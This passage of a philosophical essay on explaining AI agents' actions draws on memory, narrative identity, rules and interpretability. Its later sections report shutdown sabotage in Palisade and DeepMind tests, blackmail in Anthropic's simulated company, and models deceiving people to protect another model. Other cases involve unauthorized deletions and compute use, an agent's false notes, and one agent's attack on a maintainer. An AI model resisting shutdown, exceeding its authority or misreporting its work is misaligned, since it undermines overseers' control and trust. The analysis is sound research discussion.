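On Conway's account, human memory resembles compaction in that both select what serves a current goal. But a person who leaves out a detail one day may still recall it the next, when a smell or a question brings it back. After compaction, the model has only the summary, so it can recover an omitted detail only if the scaffold kept a copy and the agent looks for it.

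An agent can also use a transcript without anything like Tulving's awareness of oneself in time. It can read "I archived the invoices on Thursday" and act on it, whether or not it has any sense of having been there. That sense may therefore not matter for explaining the agent's next action.

### What K.C. could do without remembering

Kent Cochrane, whom researchers called K.C., suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30. Afterwards he could not remember a single event from his life. He kept much of his general knowledge, including knowledge about himself. He knew that his family had a summer cottage and where it was, but could not recall ever being there. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, his mind was blank.

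K.C. could still play chess and card games, though, and we can explain a particular chess move by the position on the board, as we would for anyone else. Donna Kwan and colleagues reported in 2012 that when he chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, he valued future rewards much as other people do. So someone can act intelligibly, and even take the future into account, without remembering any of their past. The same could be true of an agent that starts every run with an empty memory store.

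K.C.'s history still helps explain what he did. In 1991 Tulving and colleagues reported teaching him short sentences such as "medicine cured hiccup." Months later he could often supply the last word, although he remembered none of the sessions. To explain why he said "hiccup" rather than "fever", we have to mention those sessions. Training explains some of a model's answers in the same way.

K.C.'s case counts against a strong reading of MacIntyre, on which people must be able to place their actions in a remembered story of their own. A weaker reading still fits his case, because other people could tell the story for him. They also did much of the practical work that his memory couldn't, such as keeping track of his plans. An agent depends similarly on whoever maintains its scaffold. If that person forgets to remove an outdated note, the agent has no memory of its own to check it against.

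### Otto's notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked whether a person's written notes can count as memory, a question that also applies to an agent's files. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because his notebook helps explain his walk in the same way that her memory helps explain hers.

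They mention four features that make the notebook count:

- It is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts on such matters without consulting it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

A memory store that the scaffold loads at the start of every run has the first two features, but an archive that the agent would have to search for may not. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full context to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where the file was. This did not improve performance on any of the benchmarks, so having access to a complete record does not necessarily work like remembering.

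The retailer's agent also seems to have accepted Thursday's note automatically, perhaps too automatically, since it could have checked the archive first. The fourth feature is harder to establish if someone could have planted the note. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require it, because people may also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. If we require it, we have to know who wrote the note before we can say the agent remembered that the archive was full. Otherwise, a planted note counts as the agent's memory just as a genuine one does.

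Critics of the Otto example think it stretches the word "memory" too far. Robert Rupert argued in 2004 that human memory has properties that a notebook lacks, such as older associations interfering with learning new ones. Natangelo similarly calls the memory features of AI products "retrieval masked as retention", because the scaffold inserts stored notes into the prompt and the model itself retains nothing. This description is accurate, but the same objection would also disqualify Otto's notebook. It may be enough, when explaining a single action, that the stored notes did what a memory would have done. The differences matter more for predicting mistakes, because stored notes don't fade and can all change at once.

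### Whether a self needs a story

A life story requires more than memory. Marya Schechtman, in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), distinguishes two questions about identity. One is what makes someone at fifty the same person as someone at twenty. The other is which actions, experiences and traits are truly a person's own, which she thinks is what people in an identity crisis are asking. She argues that people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as an unfolding story. They must be able to explain parts of the story when asked, and it must fit reality, so someone who sincerely says he led the French at Waterloo does not become Napoleon.

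In *Oneself as Another* (1990), Paul Ricoeur distinguishes being the same over time from being a self over time. A person's character may stay the same through habit. But someone who keeps a promise after their feelings have changed is constant in another way, by standing by their word. Ricoeur thinks the stories we tell about ourselves connect these two kinds of constancy.

Galen Strawson rejects most of this in "Against Narrativity" (2004). He denies both that people experience their lives as stories and that they ought to. Some people, whom he calls Diachronic, naturally think of themselves as something that was there in the further past and will be there in the further future, while others, whom he calls Episodic, do not. Strawson counts himself as Episodic. He knows that he has a past, but doesn't feel that the self he is now was there in it. He thinks the past can shape us without our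 telling a story about it, as years of practice shape a musician's performance even if the musician doesn't recall them while playing.

Schechtman replied in 2007 by weakening her requirement. The story can stay implicit, and being a person only requires recognizing that one's past and future have implications now, for example that one still owes a debt. Anthony Rudd's "In Defence of Narrative" (2009) defends narrative views like MacIntyre's by arguing that even Strawson's Episodic people need narrative to make sense of what they do. Strawson had anticipated part of this argument, writing that the claim is trivial if making coffee counts as a narrative because one has to do things in the right order.

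An agent with a to-do list easily meets the coffee-making standard. Schechtman's weaker requirement is more interesting, because an agent's scaffold can make its past have consequences for the present. After the deletions, Yue's agent told her that it had written a rule into its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." It added, "It won't happen again." If a person said this, Ricoeur would take it as a commitment to stand by. The agent's rule will have an effect only if the scaffold loads the file next time and the model follows it.

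### A shopkeeper's account of itself

In 2025 an agent explained its own behavior in a way that failed Schechtman's second condition. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and its partner Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

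On March 31 Claudius referred to a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs about restocking, but no such person existed. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address, to sign a contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that it was a language model, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

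Claudius eventually wrote about the date, which was April 1. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to employees and stopped claiming to be a person.

Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. The system prompt had called Claudius "a digital agent", so it had the information that it wasn't human. The same prompt had also given it a name, a home office and the role of the owner. Anthropic says parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was using Slack when it had been told it was using email, but doesn't claim that any of these details caused the episode.

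The invented meeting may have helped the agent recover. Once it was in the notes, later steps started from a text in which the confusion had an explanation and was over. This is only a guess, but one could test it by running the agent from the same point with and without the note. The note still gave a false account of what had happened. A reader with only the agent's memory would have concluded that somebody at Anthropic had played a joke on it, and would have needed evidence from the security staff to find out otherwise.

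### Whose story it would be

To write the agent's biography, the retailer's staff would first have to decide what the biography is about. It could be about the weights, but the same weights run both of the retailer's agents and may serve many other customers at the same time. None of these events changes the weights, and their training history doesn't include the full archive or Thursday's note.

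A single run has a clear beginning and end, and its whole past is in the context window until the first compaction. But if each run is a separate subject, the agent that wrote the note is not the agent that deleted the records, and the story of Tuesday's run begins with a note from a different agent.

A third candidate is the persona, the character that the model plays, such as Claudius or a helpful assistant. It can outlast a run, and perhaps a change of model. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, doubts that it is stable enough, because one instruction to play a villain can reverse what the character appears to believe. Two agents could also have the same persona without ever sharing notes.

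In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. In the definition that Congdon quotes, one running instance of a model succeeds another if it receives the earlier instance's conversational history as its context, and a thread is a series of such successors. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that Chalmers compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even though many machines around the world run it.

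Jonathan Birch thinks this is not enough to make a persisting individual. In his example, quoted by Keeling and Street in *What's it like to be a chat?* (2026), a doctor promises patients that they will see the same doctor at every appointment, because whoever sees them next will have a full transcript of their conversations. A patient would rightly answer that notes don't turn one doctor into another. Keeling and Street reply that the two doctors have different minds, while two instances of the same model are functional duplicates. If the second doctor had the same memories and dispositions as the first, we would probably accept the continuity. The forum post adds that a doctor's mood also depends on things like coffee, whereas the model receives only the text.

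These replies work best when the second instance gets the entire context. After compaction it gets a summary, and a new run may get only a few notes from the memory store. The later instance is still a duplicate of the same model, but it lacks most of the information the earlier one had, so it is more like Birch's second doctor. A strict reading of Chalmers's definition would end the thread at the first compaction. We could instead say that continuity comes in degrees, as Derek Parfit did for people, and that a fuller summary preserves more of it.

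Keeling and Street also argue that a character exists in the exchange between the user and the model rather than inside the model. They compare the exchange to a role-playing game, in which the players create characters together. This view fits a chat better than it fits the retailer's agent, which deletes records at night with no user present.

The chain of runs joined by the memory store seems to be the most useful subject for explaining the 412 deletions, since it includes both the writing of the note and the deletions. Unlike a life, such a chain can be copied or restored to an earlier state. If the staff had copied the memory store on Monday and given it to two agents, both would have started Tuesday with the same note about Thursday. If they had restored a backup from Wednesday of the previous week, the next run would have had no trace of the note. We can record all this in a branching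 diagram with dates, much as programmers record versions of a file. The diagram would not have the single main character that MacIntyre and Schechtman have in mind, but an investigator wouldn't need one to explain the deletions.

### Five kinds of continuity

Natangelo proposes a way to ask whether an AI system remains the same conversation partner over time. His Narrative Continuity Test has five axes, and he holds that a system must satisfy all of them together:

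- **Situated memory:** It keeps important facts, places them in time and recalls them when they matter.
- **Goal persistence:** It keeps its objectives until it has completed them or openly revised them.
- **Autonomous self-correction:** It notices its own errors, and its corrections last.
- **Stylistic and semantic stability:** It keeps a recognizable manner and consistent positions, and explains any change.
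- **Persona and role continuity:** It keeps its declared identity and the limits of its role.

Despite its name, this is a conceptual framework and not yet a test. Natangelo sets out no procedure or pass mark and leaves measuring systems to later work. The axes are still useful for describing failures. Claudius failed to keep its role when it claimed to be a person. An agent that loses a ban when its context is compacted fails on memory and perhaps also on goal persistence.

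Natangelo also makes the stronger claim that reliable agency requires at least this continuity. K.C.'s case makes this hard to accept in general. He could not have said when a conversation from the previous week took place, yet he remained the same person and did many things for good reasons. The claim is more plausible for a system that others rely on over many sessions, which is the use Natangelo has in mind.

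He also argues that larger models and longer contexts can't provide continuity, because models keep no state between calls. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some of the failures have a simpler remedy, since a program outside the model preserved over 90% of the inserted constraints. Natangelo could object that this only replays stored text, but a user with a food allergy mainly needs the warning to reach the model when the conversation turns to meals, and a program that adds it every time would do that.

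## What roles, rules and organisations add to the explanation

If a program restores a ban that has dropped out of an agent's context, someone has decided that the agent should have that ban. Such decisions make up much of an institutional setting, and they can help explain an action in different ways. A company's rules can make an act count as a particular kind of act. Its roles and instructions can shape what the agent thinks people expect of it. Its permissions, incentives and supervision can explain why the act was possible. MacIntyre's claim that settings make intentions intelligible covers all three, but an investigator needs different evidence for each.

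### Rules that make an act what it is

John Rawls's "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) explains how a rule can be part of what an action is. On the summary view, a rule records how people have decided similar cases, such as a rule against telling fatally ill people what their illness is. Someone can be fatally ill, ask about it and get an answer whether or not anybody has such a rule, and people who follow the rule may reconsider it each time. On the practice view, rules define an activity, and some actions exist only within it. Stealing a base, for example, is possible only in a game of baseball, although people can run or throw a ball without one. Players can't reconsider these rules case by case, so a batter who asks for four strikes because that would be best on this occasion has misunderstood the game.

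According to Rawls, a man who says he is hurrying to pay someone because he promised to pay today has explained the payment by placing it in the practice of promising. Why people should have that practice is a separate question. Rawls was defending utilitarianism, not proposing a theory of society, but Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2009), in *Two concepts of attachment to rules*, argue that his idea of a practice still changes what might count as understanding a social action.

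The philosopher John Searle expressed a similar idea as the formula "X counts as Y in C", where X is a brute fact, such as a movement or a piece of paper, Y is an institutional fact, such as a vote or a banknote, and C is the context. Cranefield and Dignum (2019), in *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems*, build the formula into a simulated care robot, for which reading the newspaper with a patient counts as entertaining him.

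The retailer's agent makes a tool call that removes 412 records. The same call counts as housekeeping at a firm whose policy is to erase inactive customers, and as destroying evidence at a firm under a court order to keep its records. It is sabotage only if the agent deleted the records to hurt the company. That depends on the agent's reasons, because company rules determine only whether it was allowed to delete them.

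Some of the retailer's rules are only summaries of what has usually worked best. An agent might sensibly depart from "archive rather than delete", for example. The rule about 500 records is closer to a practice, since a change can be "approved" only if someone has given a person the power to approve it. An agent that skips the approval because the deletion is obviously harmless makes the batter's mistake.

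People who ask about the 412 deleted rows usually want to know why the agent exceeded its authority, rather than why the rows disappeared. Someone who has only the model and its input may be unable to tell whether the agent did exceed its authority. Defenders of the model-and-input position are right, though, that a rule changes the chance of a deletion only if it reaches the model or the software that checks its calls.

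### How METR grades overreach

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has to make such judgments when it grades incidents. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach and for deception. Its *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach by how far the agent knowingly exceeded the user's intended scope and boundaries, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or acquiring resources it was not meant to use.

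Nobody could give that score from the tool calls alone. The law firm Akerman describes an incident in which an agent used up its authorized budget of computing time, then found and used computing resources it wasn't authorized to use. The commands that started the extra jobs may have looked just like the earlier ones, but they were overreach because someone had set a budget. Overreach in METR's sense also requires the agent to act "knowingly", so an agent that had never been told about the budget would have exceeded it without overreaching.

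Identifying deception depends less on the setting. METR counts lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing approaches that reduce the risk of getting caught as deception. We can establish a lie by comparing what the agent told the user with what it had done, and both may be in the transcript. Silence is harder to judge, because an agent that doesn't mention a failed test is concealing something only if its role includes reporting failures.

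Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR sorts the incidents into four tiers of severity according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, so each tier reflects what an organisation would have needed to do as well as what the agent did. A Claude model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

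These counts are weak evidence of how often agents overreach. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests. METR picked them because they were interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR concedes that the limited detail in those documents makes many incidents harder to grade.

### What the agent takes people to expect

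A rule can make an agent's deletion unauthorized even if the agent never receives the rule. To influence the agent's choice, the rule must be in the model's input, often as part of a role. When Cranefield and Dignum's robot recognizes the morning routine, it expects to wake the patient, serve coffee and read the paper with him. A norm of the routine requires the robot to ask whether he wants coffee before making any. The routine provides expectations that the designers would otherwise have to specify for each situation.

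Language models learn many such expectations from text that people wrote, so a few words about a role may have a large effect. The model may treat deletion as its job if the retailer's system prompt calls the agent a "database cleaner", but as a last resort if the prompt calls it a "records officer". The staff could test this by running Tuesday's task again with only the title changed.

This influence passes through the input, so the screening-off argument fully applies to it. The setting still helps to explain where the text came from and whether the expectation was correct. For example, an agent may delete records because it assumes its employer wants them deleted. That assumption may be wrong, and the mistake may lie with whoever wrote the job description.

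### Why the act was possible

Boer and Sileno have revised their 2018 chapter, *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, to cover language model agents. The chapter argues that a company that deploys an agent also sets up an institutional arrangement. The system's design allocates practical powers, duties, burdens of proof, access to information and opportunities to contest a decision. At the retailer, the agent had the power to delete records but no access to what the engineer knew about the archive. Nobody had a duty to check a change to fewer than 500 records.

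An agent may have the power to do something without being authorized to do it. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran cyber tests in which a Claude agent engaged in social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information). SoftwareSeni explains that the testers had deliberately given the agent open internet access, and quotes the institute's statement that "this was not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment". But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) points out that no one had specifically authorized what the agents did in this and two other incidents. The open access explains how the agent could reach people outside the test, but not why it used the access that way, since an agent with the same access could have stayed within the test.

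Permissions can affect the outcome without being in the input, as when the retailer's second agent made a delete call that failed. A salesman may bend the rules for a bonus, but the retailer's agent receives no bonus, so an organisation's incentives can affect the agent only through its training or instructions. Supervision mostly explains why an act continued or had the effects it did. METR notes that none of the agents in its 44 incidents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase its records, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. Incident frameworks list such organisational causes alongside faults in the system itself.

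### Disposition or situation

When an agent does something alarming, some people blame the model and others blame the circumstances. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. In *The Person and the Situation* (1991), Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett argue that we attribute too much of people's behaviour to character and too little to circumstances, a habit Ross had named the fundamental attribution error.

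An experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) supports them. Students at a theological seminary walked to another building to give a talk, and on the way passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Speaking about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. Ross and Nisbett also report that someone's behavior in one situation only weakly predicts their behavior in a different one, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation (0.3 squared).

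The philosopher Gilbert Harman concluded in 1999 that there may be no character traits of the kind we ordinarily believe in, such as honesty or kindness. Gopal Sreenivasan replied that testing each person once can't show whether they have a trait, and that people may not see a situation as the experimenter does. A child who pockets some loose change may not think of it as stealing. Rachana Kamtekar objected that Harman had the wrong idea of character. She argued that the ancient philosophers saw character as a way of reasoning about situations, so a person of good character will often act differently when the situation differs. John Doris, who sides with Harman, allows for narrow traits, such as honesty in exams.

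Researchers can separate model and situation much better than psychologists can separate person and situation, because they can change either one while holding the other fixed. But the effects of model and situation may not simply add up. If a warning stops one model but not another, how much of the behavior is due to the model depends on which models and situations the researchers included.

### Models that resisted shutdown

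In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, ran an experiment that varied both the model and the situation. According to ScienceAlert, Palisade gave 13 models mathematical problems to solve in a sandbox. After several problems, each model received a warning that the next one would trigger a shutdown. The model could continue and let the shutdown happen, or prevent it, for example by changing a file's permissions.

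According to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. In Palisade's first report, that number fell to 7 when the prompt asked o3 to allow the shutdown. The change in wording greatly reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for a simpler explanation. They rebuilt the test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 episodes in each condition. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply.

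| Situation | Episodes in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| The prompt doesn't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt says a shutdown may come and Gemini must allow it | 84% |
| The prompt also says that this takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and Gemini will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

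In the 93% of episodes outside the 7% in the first row, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its results rather than sabotage the shutdown. When the prompt had mentioned the shutdown in advance and Gemini still failed to comply, its chain of thought referred to finishing the task or not losing its work. In 89% of those episodes, the chain of thought also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Like the child with the loose change, Gemini may have interpreted the situation differently from the experimenters.

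Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the prompt gave the model two conflicting goals without making clear which took priority. They think such ambiguity could cause accidents, since users can't foresee every conflict in their instructions, but they see little evidence of a drive to survive. The wording that achieved 100% also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 episodes with each model.

The explanation is convincing for Gemini, with two reservations. The successful prompt also instructed Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes treated stopping altogether as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearer instructions on how to comply. It is also debatable whether the earlier prompt was ambiguous, since it required Gemini to allow the shutdown, and most people would understand that this might leave the problems unfinished.

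Palisade replied with clearer instructions. In one prompt, allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Most models then resisted less, but some continued. xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 93% of runs before the change and 97% after it. News Ghana's account suggests that the instruction's position also mattered, with Grok 4 resisting in 72% of runs under one explicit instruction and 97% when the instruction was in the system prompt.

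Palisade thought that neither ambiguity nor survival could fully explain the behavior. It thought the most likely explanation was that training with rewards had taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. In *All Compute Is Food*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Palisade's director Jeffrey Ladish likewise attributes the behavior to a strong drive to complete tasks, not to a proper survival drive.

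Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their environment and found these less effective than their own. A small project published by BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, then tested DeepMind's wording in Palisade's environment. With the original prompt, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's runs. With DeepMind's wording, it never resisted. One hundred runs without resistance don't rule out a low rate of it. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. For DeepMind's 1,000 episodes, a true rate of about 0.3% would give the same chance.

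The two sides are closer than the headlines about a "survival drive" suggest. Salt dissolves both because of what it is and because someone put it in water. Similarly, Gemini had a narrow disposition, of the kind Doris describes, to finish its task unless something clearly outranked it, and an unclear prompt is the sort of situation that brings this disposition out. Whether we cite the disposition or the prompt depends on the comparison. The prompt's wording explains why Gemini complied in one condition rather than another, but not why two models behave differently under the same prompt.

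There is still disagreement about how far the behavior extends. One critic of the DeepMind analysis argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a model that reasons its way to this conclusion once may do so in many other situations. On this view, the clearer prompt outweighed the reasoning but did not remove it, and nobody can add a sentence to the prompt for every harmful shortcut. Nanda replied that the model's tendency to follow instructions and the fact that a shutdown would interrupt its task were enough to explain the results. He did not claim to have ruled out a more general explanation.

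Raising the stakes in the prompt could help reveal a survival drive, but DeepMind did it only where compliance was already perfect, so a weak preference for staying on might have made no visible difference. It could have shown up with the prompt that produced 84%, where the rate could still rise or fall. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) reports that Palisade found more resistance when the model was told it would never run again. That result is consistent with self-preservation, although the same sentence may also have made the task seem more urgent.

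A drive to complete tasks is a weaker explanation for the results of a 2026 experiment. Researchers at two campuses of the University of California asked seven models to do something that would shut down another model. As Fortune (2026) reports, all seven went to great lengths to protect the other model, including by deceiving people and disabling the shutdown. These models were working against their task, and they were not at risk themselves. This suggests that a drive to complete tasks won't explain every case in which an agent interferes with a shutdown. It doesn't refute that explanation for the mathematics test, because the same kind of behavior can have different causes in different situations.

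### Blackmail in a simulated company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic designed a situation in which an agent could hardly avoid a conflict. The agent has a harmless business goal, such as promoting American competitiveness, and can read a fictional company's email and send messages without anyone's approval. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and will replace it with another system that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

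Anthropic tested 16 models and varied the threat of replacement separately from the conflict between the agent's goal and the company's new direction. In a scenario about leaking company secrets, either one alone could be enough to make models leak. When neither was present, no model leaked anything. Forbidding blackmail in the system prompt made it much rarer but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic concluded that the harmful acts came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning", in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). But Anthropic also says that it deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and that the models preferred ethical ways when these were available. So the scenario explains why a model chose blackmail rather than an ethical option that would have worked, such as a polite appeal.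 Explaining why it chose blackmail rather than accepting its replacement also requires looking at the model, since other models in the same position could have accepted replacement more often.

The scenario also put a threat, a secret and a deadline close together. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have made blackmail stand out, much as a gun on stage leads an audience to expect a shot. A model trained on many thrillers could be continuing the plot. In that case, "deliberate strategic reasoning" would correctly describe the text but not explain why the model wrote it.

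Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. If it had only been playing a part in what it took to be fiction, we would expect more blackmail in the runs where it said it was being tested.

However, Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not assign the belief, so these percentages do not measure the effect of believing the case is real. For example, the model may be more likely to call the situation real when it is already reasoning toward blackmail, and more likely both to suspect a test and to refrain when it is reasoning cautiously. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but a better experiment would vary the evidence the agent receives about whether the company exists.

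Anthropic knew of no such case in a real deployment when it published the results. METR leaves tests designed to provoke misbehavior out of its catalogue, and says in its *Progress Report* that it gave little weight to such demonstrations when it assessed the risk. Both choices are reasonable for estimating how often agents will blackmail someone at work. But an artificial scenario has an advantage for explaining an agent's actions, because its designers know which features they put in and can remove them one at a time.

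### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Outside a laboratory, it may be unclear who put what into an agent's context. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The maintainers want every contribution to have a human behind it who understands the change, and they had reserved this task for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. The post used what the agent had found about him online and accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

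Shambaugh described the events in "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me". Closing the request counted as applying a policy under the project's rules, but the agent's post presented it as discrimination.

At first, outsiders could not tell whether the agent had written the attack unprompted or on somebody's orders. About a week later, its operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had set the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, with very little supervision. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. They also shared the file describing the agent's character, which OpenClaw, the agent's scaffold, loads into the context. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down.

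This changed the explanation considerably. Someone who knew only about the post might have thought that an ordinary coding agent had attacked someone over a rejected contribution. The file gives a reason to expect a fight, although it contained no instruction to attack anyone. The instruction to blog, the agent's own accounts and the lack of review explain how the attack could go online without a human decision. But the model is also part of the explanation, because another model with the same file might have written an angry post about the policy without attacking Shambaugh's character.

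The operator did not know where every line of the file had come from. They guessed that some had changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for agents. They had also switched between models from several companies. An investigator who wanted to rerun the agent without the combative lines would therefore need to know which model wrote the post and what the file contained at the time.

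The account is anonymous, and the operator had an obvious motive to deny ordering the attack. Shambaugh thought it more likely than not that the agent had acted without direction. If the operator did order it, the post would be harassment by a person using a tool, even though the agent's text might be identical.

### How much of Moltbook was human

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a site where only agents were supposed to post. The security company Wiz later found that the site did not check whether posts came from agents, and that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents. Within days of the opening, before Wiz's findings, people were sharing screenshots of agents that discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion or declared their hostility to humanity. Many readers took these as evidence of what agents do when nobody is directing them.

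In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people were intervening. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a person who prompts it usually breaks the rhythm. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. For example, gaps of 30, 30, 31 and 29 minutes give about 0.02, while gaps of 2, 5, 200 and 9 minutes give about 1.6.

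Li classified about 15% of active agents as autonomous, with a coefficient below 0.5, and about 55% as influenced by humans, with a coefficient above 1. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. The site went offline for 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Accounts that Li had classified as human-influenced made up almost 88% of those that returned early, which supports the classification.

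The timing of an agent's posts is indirect evidence of whether a person shaped their content. An agent may post irregularly because its runs fail or because it replies to other agents. If a person did interrupt the schedule, they may have dictated a whole manifesto or only typed "post something". A regular schedule doesn't show that the content came from the model either, because an owner could have written a religion into the agent's character file on the first day and never edited it again, and the agent would still have posted about it on schedule.

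## What the model's internals and stated reasoning can explain alone

A model usually wrote the text of a Moltbook post, whoever was behind the instructions. Someone who holds the model-and-input position would start with that model, and there is a good case for doing so. According to the screening-off argument, the past affects an agent's next step only through the model and its input. Anyone who could read the model's internal activity would therefore find the influence of Thursday's note there, along with that of the task description and the rest of the input.

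The evidence is also better than most investigators get. Emails get lost and people misremember, but anyone with the weights and the recorded input can recompute the model's activity, change one part of it, and check whether the agent still makes the delete call. The findings may also apply widely, because a mechanism that makes the model follow outdated notes could cause trouble at every company that uses the model, whereas the history of Thursday's note concerns one retailer. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the activity researchers can read and how far they can trust the reasoning that models write down.

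### Tracing an answer through the network

A single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way around this that they developed at Anthropic. They train a second network to imitate the parts of the model that process information at each position in the text. Its units, called features, are rarely active, and many of them respond to something a person can recognize, such as the state of Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers then take these steps:

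1. They substitute the features for the original neurons and add correction terms wherever the two give different results.
2. They hold the model's attention fixed. Attention is the part of the network that moves information from one position in the text to another.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. With attention fixed, a contribution is the feature's activity multiplied by a connection weight, and the contributions add up. A "Texas" feature with activity 4 and a weight of 0.5 toward "say Austin" would contribute 2.
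4. They discard whatever contributed little, and group similar features by hand. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or boost some of the features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters because the features are only a substitute for the original model. In a test on a small model, the uncorrected substitute picked the same next token as the original about half the time. The corrections make the two agree on the prompt being studied, but the original could still have reached its output in a different way.

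Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". It could have memorized a similar sentence, or it could have worked out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which together with features for naming a capital promoted "Austin", but there was also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". The interventions confirmed that the intermediate step made a difference:

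| What the researchers changed inside the model | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Austin |
| Suppressed the "Dallas" features | The capitals of other states |
| Suppressed the "say a capital" features | Words that are not capitals |
| Replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features | Sacramento |

### Which "why?" a graph answers

This result explains what in the model made it take this step rather than another. The model wrote "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because its "Texas" features were active and its "California" features were not. At the retailer, a similar graph might show that the words "Archive full" activated features that favored the delete tool over the archive tool. That would explain more than rerunning the input without the note, because it could help distinguish an agent that treated the note as a reason from one that merely repeated the word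 "delete".

Such a graph would be hard to get. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successes. Each graph also explains only one token of output. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, and the usual pruning removes about nine tenths of the features but reduces the behavior explained by a fifth. An agent's context may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and its delete call is one of many steps.

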